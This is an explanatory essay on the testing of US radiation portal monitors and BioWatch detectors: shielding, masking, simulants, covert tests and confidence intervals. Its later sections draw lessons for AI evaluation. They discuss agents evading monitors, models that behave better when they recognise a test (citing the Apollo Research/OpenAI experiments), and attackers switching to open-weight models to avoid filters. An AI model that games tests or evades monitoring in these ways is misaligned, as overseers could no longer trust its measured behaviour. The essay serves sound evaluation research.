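Even the ASP's improvement near the guidance level was at risk. When the office resumed trials at working ports in July 2009, the ASP gave many false alarms for certain nuclear materials, and CBP had to take extra security precautions for each one. The office planned to make the monitor less sensitive to those materials. That November, GAO told Congress it was no longer clear how much the ASP improved on existing monitors, or whether DHS could get the same performance by adjusting them.

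### Masking and the combinations nobody tested

The ASP should have been good at detecting masked sources, since it was meant to distinguish a dangerous source from a load of tiles. But the 2007 tests included too little of the masking material that the monitor would encounter at a port, and GAO told Congress that the office had not tested the limits of what the ASP could detect.

The 2008 tests included masking but never combined it with shielding, because the testers reasonably wanted to measure the effect of each separately. As a result, nobody learned how either monitor would perform against both at once, which GAO thought a real smuggling attempt might well involve. If shielding and masking each cut detection to 80% on their own, together they might cut it to 64% or far lower, and the separate results can't show which.

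The choice of nuclear material was narrow too. In 2007, Sandia found that the ASP's performance varied with the isotopic composition of the plutonium and recommended testing with more than one kind, but the 2008 tests used only weapons-grade plutonium.

DHS replied that the full range of possible concealment was "impractically large to create", and that its tests covered the range "relevant to a passive radiation scanning application". The first point is correct, but the second repeats the guidance's circular reasoning, because it defines the relevant threats by what a passive scanner can sense.

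A National Research Council committee also thought the range too large for physical tests, but it recommended that scientists model the threat objects, the passage of radiation through cargo and the detector's response, then use physical tests to check and correct the models. A few well-chosen experiments could then support predictions about many combinations that nobody had built. The committee found serious flaws in the tests before 2008 and called the 2008 round an improvement that still had shortcomings. *Evaluating Testing, Costs, and Benefits of Advanced Spectroscopic Portals* (2011) reprints its interim report.

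The schedule may also help explain why the hard cases came late or not at all. In June 2009 GAO told a House subcommittee that tying testing closely to a decision to buy creates incentives to postpone difficult tests and limit open discussion of the results.

### Undercover tests at the border

Everyone who took part in the Nevada trials could tell that they were not real smuggling, whereas the officers on duty in an undercover test do not know that the smuggler is an investigator.

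*Border Security* (Kutz, 2006), GAO testimony to a Senate subcommittee, describes such a test. In December 2005, two teams of investigators drove into the United States at the same time, one from Canada and one from Mexico, with radioactive sources in their vehicles. The portal monitors alarmed at both crossings. Officers inspected both vehicles and followed most of CBP's procedures, but they accepted the investigators' explanation for the material and let both teams in.

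The investigators chose an isotope that industry uses for its strong radioactivity. This made the test fairly easy for the monitors and hard for the officers, and it provides no evidence about detecting highly enriched uranium, which has a much weaker signal. GAO consulted an outside expert and decided that the investigators carried enough for two dirty bombs, which use explosives to scatter radioactive material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses such materials, answered that its threshold for concern was significantly higher. If the commission was right, the officers let in something less dangerous than GAO claimed, but they still found the material and believed a false account of it.

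CBP also tests itself, and GAO examined how it chose its covert tests from fiscal years 2006 to 2013. In that period, testers ran 144 operations at 86 of 655 possible sites. Most operations used radiological material, and only one or two a year used a substitute for material usable in a nuclear weapon. Road checkpoints, most of them 25 to 100 miles inside the border, made up about 5% of the sites but received 31% of the tests. CBP officials said they did not run covert tests that exceeded the equipment's technical capabilities or targeted its known vulnerabilities.

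Using only sources that the monitors can detect makes sense if the purpose is to test officers. If the monitor does not register a source, the test cannot show whether the officer would have responded properly, and CBP examined the limits of the equipment in separate tests that its staff knew about. But the success rate, which DHS kept out of GAO's public report, cannot be the share of smugglers that CBP would catch, because real smugglers have no reason to limit themselves to sources that the monitors can detect.

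DHS agreed to choose its covert tests based on risk. GAO later reported that by November 2016 CBP was using a threat matrix that listed the countries dangerous shipments were most likely to come from and the cargoes that could mask them. The matrix was a better starting point than the threat guidance because it was based on what a smuggler might do.

Another group of GAO investigators avoided the ports altogether. GAO's *Border Security* (2007) reports that they crossed from Canada unchallenged at places where CBP did not appear to have staff or monitoring equipment. According to Washington Technology's *GAO* (2007), they made three undetected crossings with bags that simulated radioactive contraband. A resident reported a fourth crossing to the Border Patrol, whose agents could not find the investigators. Better portal monitors would not have affected any of these crossings, which show that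 a smuggler had another way in. GAO warned that its choice of locations was not representative, so the results do not measure how well the government guards the border as a whole.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

DHS had to account for such choices when it estimated the risk of biological attack. Its 2006 Bioterrorism Risk Assessment was a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents by the danger they posed. It represented an attack as a tree of events, starting with a terrorist group's decision to attack and ending with the possibility that it would attack again. Experts supplied a probability for each branch, including those for the terrorists' decisions.

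In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council objected that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input". A fixed probability suits a natural disaster, because building a sea wall does not change a hurricane's course, but terrorists can observe a defence and adjust to it. If DHS ranked anthrax first and bought enough medicine to treat a whole city, attackers might turn to another agent, and the ranking would be out of date. The committee raised the same objection to the part of the DHS model that covered repeated attacks, because it thought the first attack would change every assumption in the model.

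The committee proposed several ways to calculate the attackers' choices. In one, the government invests in defences that the attackers can see, the attackers choose the attack that best serves their aims, and the government then responds with whatever its investments have made available. The government looks for the investments that leave it best off after the attackers have chosen. The committee also discussed red-teaming, in which people play the attackers and try to win. According to the National Academies text, a team trying to win gives planners a clearer idea of how the defenders would respond to each course of action.

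The committee advised DHS not to base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected these and other faults, including mathematical errors. DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later versions, which left the department to judge which ones qualified.

The committee was right that attackers respond to defences, but its models also need inputs that nobody knows well, such as what a terrorist group wants and how much it has noticed about the defences. A model in which attackers always find the best option will exaggerate the danger from a group that copies old methods or misunderstands the defences. Analysts can calculate the risk twice, once as if no attacker responds and once as if all of them do, and treat the results as lower and upper limits.

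### What switching does to a 90% detector

Smugglers can cross an imaginary border either at a port or through open country. Of every 100 attempts, 80 go through the port and 20 through open country, and at first all succeed. The government then installs a detector at the port that stops 90% of the attempts there. The table shows what happens if some smugglers respond by changing route.

| Situation | Attempts at the port | Attempts through open country | Attempts that succeed | Reduction in risk |
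|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 80 | 20 | 100 | |
| Detector, nobody switches | 80 | 20 | 28 | 72% |
| Detector, half of the port's smugglers switch | 40 | 60 | 64 | 36% |
| Detector, all of them switch | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% |

The detector works equally well in every row. The reduction in risk is 0.9 multiplied by the share of attempts that still go through the port, and no test of the detector can measure that share.

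A detector can be useful even if every smuggler avoids it, as long as the other route is worse for them. Suppose that 40% of attempts through open country fail even without a detector there. Smugglers who know this all use the port at first, and all 100 succeed. Once the port has a detector, an attempt there has a 10% chance of success, compared with 60% through open country. All the smugglers therefore switch to open country, and 60 succeed, which is 40% fewer than before.

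In this version, a port detector that stopped only half of the attempts would be just as good, because a smuggler would still have a better chance of success on the other route (60%) than at the port (50%). Improving the detector from 50% to 90% would gain the government nothing until somebody guarded the other route. The same objection applied to the ASP, since a smuggler might respond to it by adding shielding instead of changing routes.

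Real smugglers will fall between the extremes. Some will not know about the detector, some will have a helper at the port, and some will give up. Extra shielding also adds weight and bulk, which might attract an officer's attention. But officials who multiply a detector's test score by the number of past attempts should state their assumption that no smuggler will change tactics.

### Threat models for AI safeguards

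An AI developer's threat model describes who might misuse a model, with what skill and resources, and for what purpose. The threat guidance for portal monitors was a kind of threat model. Its history is a reason to ask, of any safeguard evaluation published in 2025 or 2026, whether the evaluators chose each feature of the attacker because real attackers have it or because it made the test easier to run and score.

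Some features of a test are convenient in the same way. A fixed list of forbidden questions is easy to score, and a single conversation is easier to record than a project spread over several months and accounts. Testers hired for two weeks cost less than a team that works for a year. Any of these features may also be realistic. Two weeks is a fair test against an impulsive amateur, for instance, but evaluators who choose that limit because of their budget cannot claim to have tested against a patient group. The light-shielding assumption did no harm as long as everybody understood that it described the instrument.

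Evaluators of AI filters have less excuse for testing a narrow range of scenarios than the nuclear detection office had. Each additional scenario was expensive for the office because it needed weapons-usable material, a secure site and real cargo. An AI evaluator can usually add another language, a longer conversation or a different group of testers for much less. Evaluators can also widen the range until the filter fails, as the 2008 testers did with shielding, and publish where it fails.

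Some attacks are certain to defeat a filter. For example, a thief who copies the model can run it without the filter. An evaluator learns nothing by staging that attack, but a table of results should still list it, with a score of zero for the filter, next to the measures meant to prevent it, such as computer security.

### Open-weight models as the unguarded route

Some developers release their models' weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, so attackers do not need to steal them. Anyone with suitable hardware can run these open-weight models, and users can retrain them to refuse less. The developer cannot then impose a filter or close a user's account. An attacker can use an open-weight model to avoid the safeguards on a guarded AI service, much as a smuggler can avoid the detectors at a port by crossing the border in open country.

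The value of a filter therefore depends partly on how much help an attacker could get elsewhere. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has a 20% chance of success using a company's best model without a filter, a 5% chance with one, and a 15% chance using the best open-weight model. Tested alone, the filter appears to cut the risk by three-quarters. But the attacker will switch to the open-weight model, so the real reduction is from 20% to 15%, or one-quarter. If a new open-weight model raises the attacker's chance to 20%, the filter no longer reduces the risk from this attacker, although it blocks as many requests as before.

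How long a filter stays useful therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind guarded ones. Evaluators can estimate the lag by giving both kinds of model the same tasks and counting the months until an open-weight model matches an earlier guarded one. If the lag is six months, a filter gives about six months of protection against attackers who switch to open-weight models, and the developer and governments can use that time to prepare other defences.

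An estimate of this kind depends on the tasks used to measure the lag. Computer hacking exercises are convenient because a computer can check whether the model succeeded, but a lag measured on them may not hold for biology, where part of the work takes place in a laboratory. The estimate may also be too long if the evaluators test the open-weight model as released, because an attacker could improve it with further training or better tools. It may be too short for attackers who lack the hardware and skill to run a large model themselves. The estimate is also based on past releases, so it can become obsolete as soon as a company publishes a stronger model.

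Developers could use this argument to excuse themselves from building filters, since each could say that attackers would just use another developer's model. If they all reasoned that way, no model would have a filter. The argument is a sound correction to claims about how much one filter reduces the total risk, and it gives governments a reason to ask what safeguards apply to open-weight models. It does not show that a filter on the most capable model is useless while other models are still catching up.

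### When the model is the adversary

Some AI safety measures are meant to guard against the model itself. A developer may monitor an AI agent in case it pursues an aim its users never gave it, for example by copying files without permission. The committee's criticism of the bioterrorism model applies here too. Developers can count how often an agent has misbehaved in past runs, but if the agent can learn which actions the monitor checks, it may do the same thing in a way the monitor does not check. The past rate is then a poor guide to what the agent will do once the monitor is running.

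Evaluators can test for this behaviour without believing that a particular model would do it. They can instruct a copy of the model to pursue a forbidden aim without setting off the monitor, run it many times and count its successes. This gives them an advantage over any of the bodies that examined the detectors, since DHS could not use real terrorists to test BioWatch. The method depends on the copy trying as hard as a model with aims of its own would, and a model that recognises a test may hold back.

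## Testing with stand-ins for the real attack

DHS had no safe way to test the whole of BioWatch with live agents. In 2015, Dugway was still building a chamber for such tests. Testers therefore replaced the agent with a simulant, a harmless substance or organism that resembles the dangerous one in some respects, and usually ran the tests in a chamber instead of a city. Each substitution made a test possible but added a reason to doubt that the result would hold in a real attack.

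### Four tests and what each left out

GAO counted four tests as the main evidence about BioWatch Gen-2. The most complete was Dugway's 2013 chamber test, which ran killed microbes at several concentrations through the whole detector, from the filter to the PCR analysis. Killing a microbe, usually with gamma rays or chemicals, makes it harmless but leaves DNA that the assay can detect.

Killed microbes may differ from live ones in how they clump, stick to a filter or break open. Dugway had killed versions of only four of the five agents, and it did not add the smoke, dust and other pollutants that can interfere with PCR. It also did not check whether a sample decays on the filter, where it may sit for up to 24 hours. If half of the usable DNA disappeared every 12 hours, a microbe caught at the start of the day would have only a quarter of its usable DNA left by collection time, and the detector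 would be a quarter as sensitive to an attack in the first hour as to one in the last.

In the same year Dugway, again using killed versions of four agents, measured how much material washing recovers from a filter and how much DNA technicians then extract from that material. Engineers can use such figures to find where the system loses most of its sample. The figures do not give the sensitivity of the whole detector, because they leave out the collector and the assay.

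The Edgewood Chemical Biological Center, an Army laboratory, tested the collector in 2010. Its staff sprayed particles into a chamber and measured what share the filter trapped and the washing recovered. They used synthetic particles and *Bacillus globigii*, a harmless bacterium that often stands in for anthrax. DHS had commissioned the test to assess the Gen-3 candidates and included Gen-2 for comparison. Edgewood tried only a few combinations of temperature and humidity, and it had no simulant organism for the other four agents.

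Los Alamos National Laboratory tested the PCR assays over several years without using air or filters. Technicians gave the assays purified DNA from the agents, copied fragments of it, and DNA from close relatives. They measured the smallest amount of agent DNA each assay could detect and whether it ignored other DNA. An expert panel had specified which environmental organisms and substances to include. The panel's list made the test consistent, but a city's soil may contain a relative of an agent that the list omits.

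DHS tried to find out how much the substitutions mattered. Dugway compared live and killed agents directly, but only for the assays, which work on material already in a test tube. It could not make the same comparison for the collector, where the difference between live and killed microbes might matter most.

### A demonstration in the open air

The Dahlgren Division of the Naval Surface Warfare Center tested the Gen-2 equipment outdoors by releasing a simulant for one of the five agents, and the equipment detected it. This is useful evidence that the equipment can work outside a laboratory, but it does not show how sensitive the equipment is, because the testers did not vary the simulant's concentration systematically or measure it independently.

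Suppose a detector signals in all ten test releases. If an independent instrument shows that the air held 50 units each time, the detector is probably reliable at 50 units. If nobody knows whether the air held 50 units or 50,000, the detector could be excellent or very poor. To find the lowest concentration the detector can reliably detect, the testers would need to lower the concentration in steps until it began to miss releases.

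The simulant also required a different PCR assay from the one that detects the real agent, so the only one of these tests to use real outdoor air did not use the assay that BioWatch laboratories rely on. An expert who advised GAO criticised the equipment used to release the simulant and the decision to test in winds below two metres a second. The expert also thought that other air samplers would have given better information about concentrations and exposure times.

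### Why the parts do not add up to a system

The National Research Council's *Review of Testing and Evaluation Methodology for Biological Point Detectors* (2005) left open whether multiplying the known efficiencies of the collector, washing, extraction and assay would predict the sensitivity of the whole detector. Some of the sample may be lost between steps, and tests of individual steps would miss that loss. One step can also affect the next. For example, washing may remove soot from the filter along with the microbes, and the soot may then block the assay.

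Small errors in the parts also multiply when they are all in the same direction. If the collector, the washing and the extraction each perform 1.5 times worse in a city than in a chamber, each result might look close enough by itself, but the detector as a whole will be about 3.4 times worse (1.5³).

The same problem arose when DHS asked how mature the Gen-3 technology was. In August 2011, the Institute for Defense Analyses scored the machine's critical parts on the Defense Department's nine-point scale of technological readiness. According to GAO's 2012 audit, all but one of the parts scored received a seven, which is fairly high. The institute did not score the whole machine, partly because an overall score could hide the strengths and weaknesses of the parts. Nobody could score the data network that would carry the results to officials, because it did not yet exist.

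DHS relied on computer models to estimate citywide performance from that of a single detector, but none of them used the results of the four tests. The models DHS used to help place its collectors also covered only one agent, so the layout might work less well for an agent that decays faster in the air.

To close the gap, modellers would have had to carry the uncertainty in the tests through to their estimate of the share of attacks the network would detect. Suppose the chamber test puts the limit of detection between 40 and 80 units, and the difference between live and killed microbes could double or halve the true figure. The limit then lies between 20 and 160 units, and modellers could simulate the same attacks at both ends of this range. If the network detected 95% of them at 20 units and 90% at 160, DHS would not need to worry about the simulant. If detection instead fell from 95% to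 30%, a better comparison of live and killed microbes would be worth a great deal of money. DHS had no such calculation, so it could not tell which faults in its tests mattered.

### The Gen-3 field test in Chicago

The Gen-3 machine had to do the laboratory's work itself, on site. DHS planned a series of tests that began with individual parts and ended in a working city. In late January 2011 the one remaining candidate went to Chicago, where DHS tested 12 Northrop Grumman prototypes indoors and outdoors, according to Defense Daily.

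Dugway had already tried to find out how dirty air would affect the machine. Some pollutants stop PCR from copying DNA, so the testers placed samples in liquid from washing real BioWatch filters, which contained whatever the filters had collected from the air. They then ran the samples through the part of the machine that does the analysis. The liquid never interfered enough to require additional testing steps.

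The idea was good, but the liquid was a pooled mixture from many filters, and DHS had not told Dugway whether the filters came from streets, buildings or subway stations. Pooling dilutes a contaminant that occurs in only a few places. If one filter in 20 had hung on a subway platform, the mixture would contain brake dust at a twentieth of the concentration in that filter's washing. Testing the 20 washings separately might have produced 19 normal results and one failure, a pattern the testers could not look for in a single mixture.

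In Chicago, the detectors on underground subway platforms malfunctioned more often than those elsewhere. Some machines needed unscheduled maintenance, and some had trouble with their positive controls, the prepared samples a machine must detect to show it is working. The evaluators attributed these problems to metallic dust from train brakes and, at other sites, to emissions from a nearby interstate highway.

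The National Assessment Group, which wrote the final report on this phase of testing, concluded that Dugway's mixture either contained much less of some contaminants than the worst sites in Chicago or did not represent them properly. Brake dust probably caused the subway failures, but this has not been proven. Platforms may also differ from other sites in vibration, temperature and humidity, and DHS did not design the trial to separate these causes. The program planned further laboratory work to investigate.

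BioWatch officials agreed that the contaminant tests had been too limited to support any conclusion. They said the first phase was meant only to survey the market, and that rigorous tests would follow in the second. This is reasonable up to a point, since nobody wants to pay for exhaustive trials of a machine that may fail a simple one. But under the test plan, the first phase was supposed to evaluate whether the machines could meet DHS's requirements, which included working in metallic dust, diesel exhaust, pollen and salt spray. Adding dust from a single platform to the Dugway test would have cost little. GAO objected that faults cost more to fix when testers find them late.

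The Chicago trial did not cover the full range of temperatures and humidity in which the machine was supposed to work, and Edgewood's earlier tests had included hot, dry air but not hot, humid air. DHS also cut back the test of the machine's communications to suit local users, so the phase did not establish whether the network performed adequately. This was a serious omission because the machine's main advantage was speed. An earlier automatic detector had crashed repeatedly during a 2008 trial in New York.

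The Los Angeles Times (2012) reported that field and laboratory tests had found the Gen-3 prototypes not durable or sensitive enough. The Chicago test was useful because, before DHS had bought thousands of detectors, it exposed a weakness that the chamber tests had not revealed.

### Relating a simulant to the real agent

The Chicago result would not have surprised the National Research Council committee that reviewed the testing of biological detectors in 2004. The Defense Department had asked it to examine a detector for military use and Dugway's proposal to build a chamber for testing whole detectors against live agents. The Army recommended restricting distribution of the committee's July 2004 report, so the public version, released in 2005, omits the technical data but keeps all the recommendations.

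The committee ranked six kinds of test by how much confidence each gives in a detector's real performance. The right-hand column of the table shows where the evidence on BioWatch Gen-2 in 2015 falls on that scale.

| Level | Kind of test | Evidence on BioWatch Gen-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Components with simulants | Dugway and Edgewood tests |
| 2 | Components with live agents | The assays only |
| 3 | Whole system with simulants | Dugway chamber test |
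| 4 | Whole system with live agents | None |
| 5 | Whole system with simulants in realistic conditions | Dahlgren demonstration, with unmeasured concentrations and a different assay |
| 6 | Whole system with live agents in realistic conditions | None |

The committee ranked testing with a harmless simulant in dirty air (level 5) above testing with a deadly agent in clean air (level 4) because complex systems usually perform worse in the field than in the laboratory. Level 5 was the minimum that a detector should pass before certification, and the committee assumed that nobody would permit level 6. It also warned that the Dugway chamber, although probably necessary in the end, would not be enough by itself.

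Level 5 requires a simulant that testers can take outside. The National Research Council preferred killed related strains, dead microbes from a harmless or nearly harmless relative of the agent. They are easier to grow and handle than the agent, so testers can use them more often and in more places. Ideally, testers could also relate the simulant's effect on the detector to the real agent's effect, and measure exactly how much simulant they had released. Of the four simulants in common use, its committee thought only *Bacillus globigii* was a reasonable surrogate for a full range of the agents' properties.

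The relation between simulant and agent can then take the place of a live release. In the simplest version, testers expose one component to both the live agent and the simulant, and the whole detector to the simulant alone. They estimate the missing fourth result as follows:

*Limit for the live agent, whole detector = limit for the simulant, whole detector × (limit for the live agent, component ÷ limit for the simulant, component)*

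In an invented example, the assay needs 30 units of the live agent but only 20 of the simulant, and the whole detector can detect the simulant at 60 units. The estimated limit for the live agent is 60 × 30/20, or 90 units. This estimate holds only if the whole detector also needs 1.5 times as much of the live agent as of the simulant. If live microbes clump together and the filter catches fewer of them, the true limit will be higher. Testers can look for such differences by repeating the comparison for the other components, and by checking their model's predictions against whole-system tests run afterward.

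DHS said that it had based its testing of Gen-2 on this framework. GAO found that Dugway had not used killed related strains in its test of the whole detector, and that DHS had never tested Gen-2 systematically under the most realistic conditions possible. More realistic tests were practical. *Boston subway system to be used to test new sensors* (phys.org, 2012) described a plan to release an inert form of a harmless bacterium in subway stations that August. The organisers published a draft environmental assessment, invited comments for 45 days and held a public forum, and nobody raised a safety objection during that period.

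### Harmless tasks and simulated worlds for AI

AI evaluators make both kinds of substitution. A proxy task works like a simulant because it is harmless but requires skills similar to those needed for a harmful task. To learn whether a model could help with a dangerous experiment, an evaluator may ask it to plan a safe one with comparable steps. A simulated environment takes the place of the chamber. For example, an evaluator gives an AI agent the files and email of an invented company and records whether it copies documents without permission.

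Proxy tasks are better for measuring what a model can do than for testing a misuse filter. The filter reacts to signs of dangerous content, and a harmless proxy should contain none, so a good filter will let it through. Evaluators could retrain the filter to block the proxy, but then they would be testing a different filter from the one in use, the same mistake Dahlgren made with its assay. To test the filter in use, they need requests that are really dangerous. This is safer than releasing anthrax to test a detector, because evaluators can make the requests in private and destroy any answer that gets through, while released anthrax can't be recovered.

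Evaluators can check a proxy the way the committee proposed checking simulants. They could give ten models both the proxy tasks and a small set of real questions, with experts grading the answers under tight security. If the two sets of scores rise and fall together, the proxy will be a fair guide to an eleventh model. But if a developer trains the new model on tasks like the proxy, its proxy score may rise without a matching increase in its ability to do harm.

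The mistake with the filter washings is also easy to repeat. Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests in short conversations but only 40% in long ones, and long conversations make up 5% of the test. The pooled result is 96%, but an attacker who always uses long conversations would face a filter that stops only 40% of requests. Evaluators should report results separately for each language, subject and length of conversation, and include enough cases of each to detect a failure.

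A simulated company, like a clean chamber, is too orderly to fully represent the real setting. It has a few tidy files, and the agent gets clear instructions and no interruptions, whereas a real company has years of contradictory documents and several people giving orders at once. Evaluators can copy some of this mess by building the simulation from records of real work, with private details removed.

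### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a spore, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested, because the text it is given often contains clues that the situation is artificial, such as an implausible company or an overly convenient temptation. A model's recognition that it is being tested is called evaluation awareness. It matters most in tests of how a model chooses to behave, since a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will produce excellent results that don't reflect its behaviour in use.

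In 2025 the testing organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI published joint experiments that show how hard it is to tell whether a model behaves well generally or only when it recognises a test. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from the user. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. The training may well have improved the models, but the test results probably overstate the improvement in ordinary use.

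The distortion could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it recognises as tests and in 10% of those it takes to be real. If it recognises 80% of the tests, evaluators will measure a rate of 2.8%. If further training only makes it better at recognising tests, so that it now recognises 95% of them, the measured rate falls to about 1.5%. The developer may then report that the training halved misbehaviour, although the rate in real use is still 10%.

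One response is to look inside the model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the testing report published with the model) describes experiments in which researchers suppressed internal activity that they associated with recognising a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more. This method comes closer to measuring the model's ordinary behaviour than counting good answers does, but it depends on the researchers having found the right internal activity, and suppressing it may disturb other things too.

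AI evaluators have advantages over DHS. They can test the complete safeguard that customers encounter, with the model, filter and account monitoring all running, and repeat the test thousands of times after each change. They can also study attempts by actual users. On the committee's scale, these advantages can bring a test of a misuse filter close to level 6, which BioWatch could never reach. The advantages are smaller when evaluators test what the model itself would do, because a more realistic simulation helps only as long as the model does not recognize it as a simulation.

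Evaluators can reduce the clues that a run is a test, and publish separate misbehaviour rates for runs in which the model mentions a test in its reasoning and runs in which it doesn't. The second rate is more informative, but it will still be too low if the model recognises some of those tests without writing that down and behaves better as a result.

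## What a small number of test runs can show

Testers learn little from a test they run only a few times, however realistic it is. In early 2007 DHS's nuclear detection office tested the ASP at the Nevada Test Site in two rounds, Phase 1 and Phase 3. (Phase 2 was the writing of the Phase 1 report.) In Phase 1 the testers ran each test 15 to 60 times to measure how well the monitors performed. In Phase 3 they ran each one only 1 to 10 times so they could try more materials, shielding and cargo arrangements and use the results to improve the software.

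A few runs can reveal a serious fault, but they cannot establish that a monitor is good. If a monitor misidentifies a material half the time, five runs have a 97% chance of including at least one mistake. If it makes a mistake in an average of one run in 20, five runs have a 77% chance of including none. The office nevertheless used much of its Phase 3 report to rate and compare the monitors, and DHS later proposed to consider the results when deciding whether to certify the ASP.

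### What a score of 50% meant

According to the Phase 3 report, one ASP correctly identified one type of material 50% of the time. In a 2008 audit, GAO pointed out that with so few runs, the true rate could have been anywhere from about 15% to about 85%. Another ASP scored 34%, but its true rate could have been anywhere from about 10% to about 65%. The Phase 3 report included these ranges in its graphs but not in its text.

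The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A monitor has some true rate of success, but its score in any one test depends partly on luck. If testers repeated the whole test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Four successes in eight runs give an interval of 16% to 84%, close to the one GAO quoted. Forty successes in 80 runs, also a score of 50%, give an interval of 39% to 61%.

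A perfect score has a simpler formula. If a monitor's true rate of success is *p*, its chance of succeeding in all *n* runs is *pⁿ*. Testers can dismiss any value of *p* that would make a perfect score very unlikely, say with a chance below α. The lowest value they cannot dismiss satisfies *pⁿ* = α, so the lower limit is:

*p = α^(1/n)*

For 95% confidence α is 0.05, and for 90% it is 0.10.

| Runs, all successful | Lower limit at 90% confidence | Lower limit at 95% confidence |
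|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 63% | 55% |
| 10 | 79% | 74% |
| 15 | 86% | 82% |
| 60 | 96% | 95% |

GAO noted that five successes in five runs showed only that an ASP's success rate was at least about 60%. The report gives the confidence level for this figure as "9 percent", which must be a misprint, but the error hardly matters because both 90% and 95% give a limit of about 60%. A monitor that works only 55% of the time will still succeed in all five runs in about one test out of 20.

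### "Statistically indistinguishable"

The office repeatedly described the three suppliers' ASPs as "statistically indistinguishable". This meant only that the test had not found a difference, not that the ASPs were equally good, and a test with five runs would rarely find one. Suppose one supplier's monitor succeeds 90% of the time and another's succeeds 60% of the time. With five runs each, the standard statistical test for small samples will find a significant difference only about 5% of the time. In the other 95% of cases, the office could truthfully call the two monitors statistically indistinguishable, although one fails four times as often as the other.

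Small samples can also make a difference look more certain than it is. One supplier's ASP identified a type of material about 50% of the time, while the handheld device did so about 10% of the time, and the office called the handheld device's performance poor in comparison. GAO found that the difference between the two instruments might not be statistically significant for three of the five types of material. With 10 runs each, the most in any Phase 3 test, those rates would mean five successes against one. If the two instruments were equally good, the ASP would still come out at least that far ahead about 7% of the time. With 60 runs each, 30 successes against six would leave almost no doubt that the ASP was better.

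DHS objected that the office had stated the limits of the test near the start of its report, and that repeating them throughout would be "unnecessary and tedious". GAO answered that it only wanted the range given with the score. Writing "34%, with a range of 10% to 65%" takes only a few more words and makes it harder for a reader to quote the 34% alone. DHS did improve its practice. According to GAO, the March 2009 report on later trials in Nevada had a section on the limitations of the tests.

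More runs would not have solved every problem. The office wrote that the ASPs could detect radiation at levels as low as or lower than the PVT monitors could, but it had tested this with only one material, and the PVT monitors seemed to do better with some other materials. In other Phase 3 tests, moving the same material to a different place in the container changed how the two kinds of monitor compared. A thousand runs with the material in one place would have given a very narrow interval that applied only to that place.

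DHS was also preparing a cheaper way to run many trials. It had collected about 8,000 files of radiation readings from ordinary cargo, and planned to add a threat material's signal to them by computer and see whether each monitor's software detected it. This would show how the monitors performed with many kinds of cargo without anyone moving uranium. However, if the added signal differed from the real one, every trial would share the same error. DHS said it was collecting data to check the method.

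### One false positive in ten million

The Gen-3 biological detector had to meet a much stricter, though ambiguous, limit of one false positive in 10 million. DHS promised in its test plan to estimate the false positive rate from the results with "statistical techniques" that it did not describe. GAO found that DHS ran 20 trials per agent in the assay tests and 15 per agent at Dugway. The Dugway researchers nevertheless concluded that airborne contaminants did not raise the false positive rate.

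The formula for a perfect score shows how little these trials could establish. If the true false positive rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that testers cannot dismiss at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small:

*p ≈ 3/n*

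Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. Even if all 20 assay trials for an agent were clean, the exact formula allows a rate of up to 14%, which is 1.4 million times the limit. With 15 clean trials, the rate could be as high as 18%.

To show a rate below one in 10 million, DHS would have needed about 30 million clean trials. Even if each analysis counted as a trial, the entire planned network would have taken almost four and a half years to produce that many. DHS would therefore have had to buy the network before it could check whether the network met a condition for purchase. Testing with fewer detectors would have taken even longer.

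Even a detector that just met the requirement would probably have failed such a test. If its true rate were exactly one in 10 million, it would get through 30 million trials without a false positive only 5% of the time. A detector with a third of that rate would pass 37% of the time, and one with a tenth of it would pass 74%. To be likely to pass a test that allows no failures, a supplier therefore has to build something much better than the buyer asked for.

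This arithmetic supports both DHS's claim that it could not prove such a low rate by experiment and GAO's advice to find another measure or stop treating the limit as essential. One alternative would have been to test the stages separately. Suppose a detector gives a false positive only if a screening assay and a verification assay are both wrong. If the first is wrong once in 1,000 analyses, and the second is wrong in one of every 10,000 cases where the first is wrong, the combined rate is one in 10 million. Testers could check the two rates with about 3,000 and 30,000 trials without an error, about a thousandth of the original number. But the second set of trials would have to use samples that had already caused a false positive in the first assay. A harmless relative of anthrax that shares the DNA both assays look for can cause a false positive in both, so testing the second assay on ordinary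 samples would make the combined rate look far too low.

### A million answers without a failure

AI evaluators can run many more trials than DHS could, because a computer can produce and score thousands of answers overnight, but the rule of three still applies to their results. If a developer reports that its model gave no harmful answers in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be 1%. At that rate, a million such requests a year would lead to about 10,000 harmful answers. Readers therefore need to know the number of attempts to interpret a report of no failures.

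*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) shows what larger tests can add. Its title refers to a success rate of 99.999%, or at most 10 failures in a million. The tests used families of similar mathematics problems that today's models almost always solve. For some combinations of model and problem family, researchers found no failures at an evaluation size of one million and gave an upper limit of 5.3 failures per million. The rule of three gives a limit of three per million because it uses 95% confidence, while the researchers' figure matches the exact formula at 99.5% confidence. Reports of such limits should therefore state the confidence level.

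The tests were also large enough to distinguish models that would have looked equal in shorter tests. On one family of problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed 0.0254% of the time and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct failed 0.0614% of the time. On a test of 1,000 questions, the first would get a perfect score 78% of the time and the second 54% of the time.

### Five successes against four

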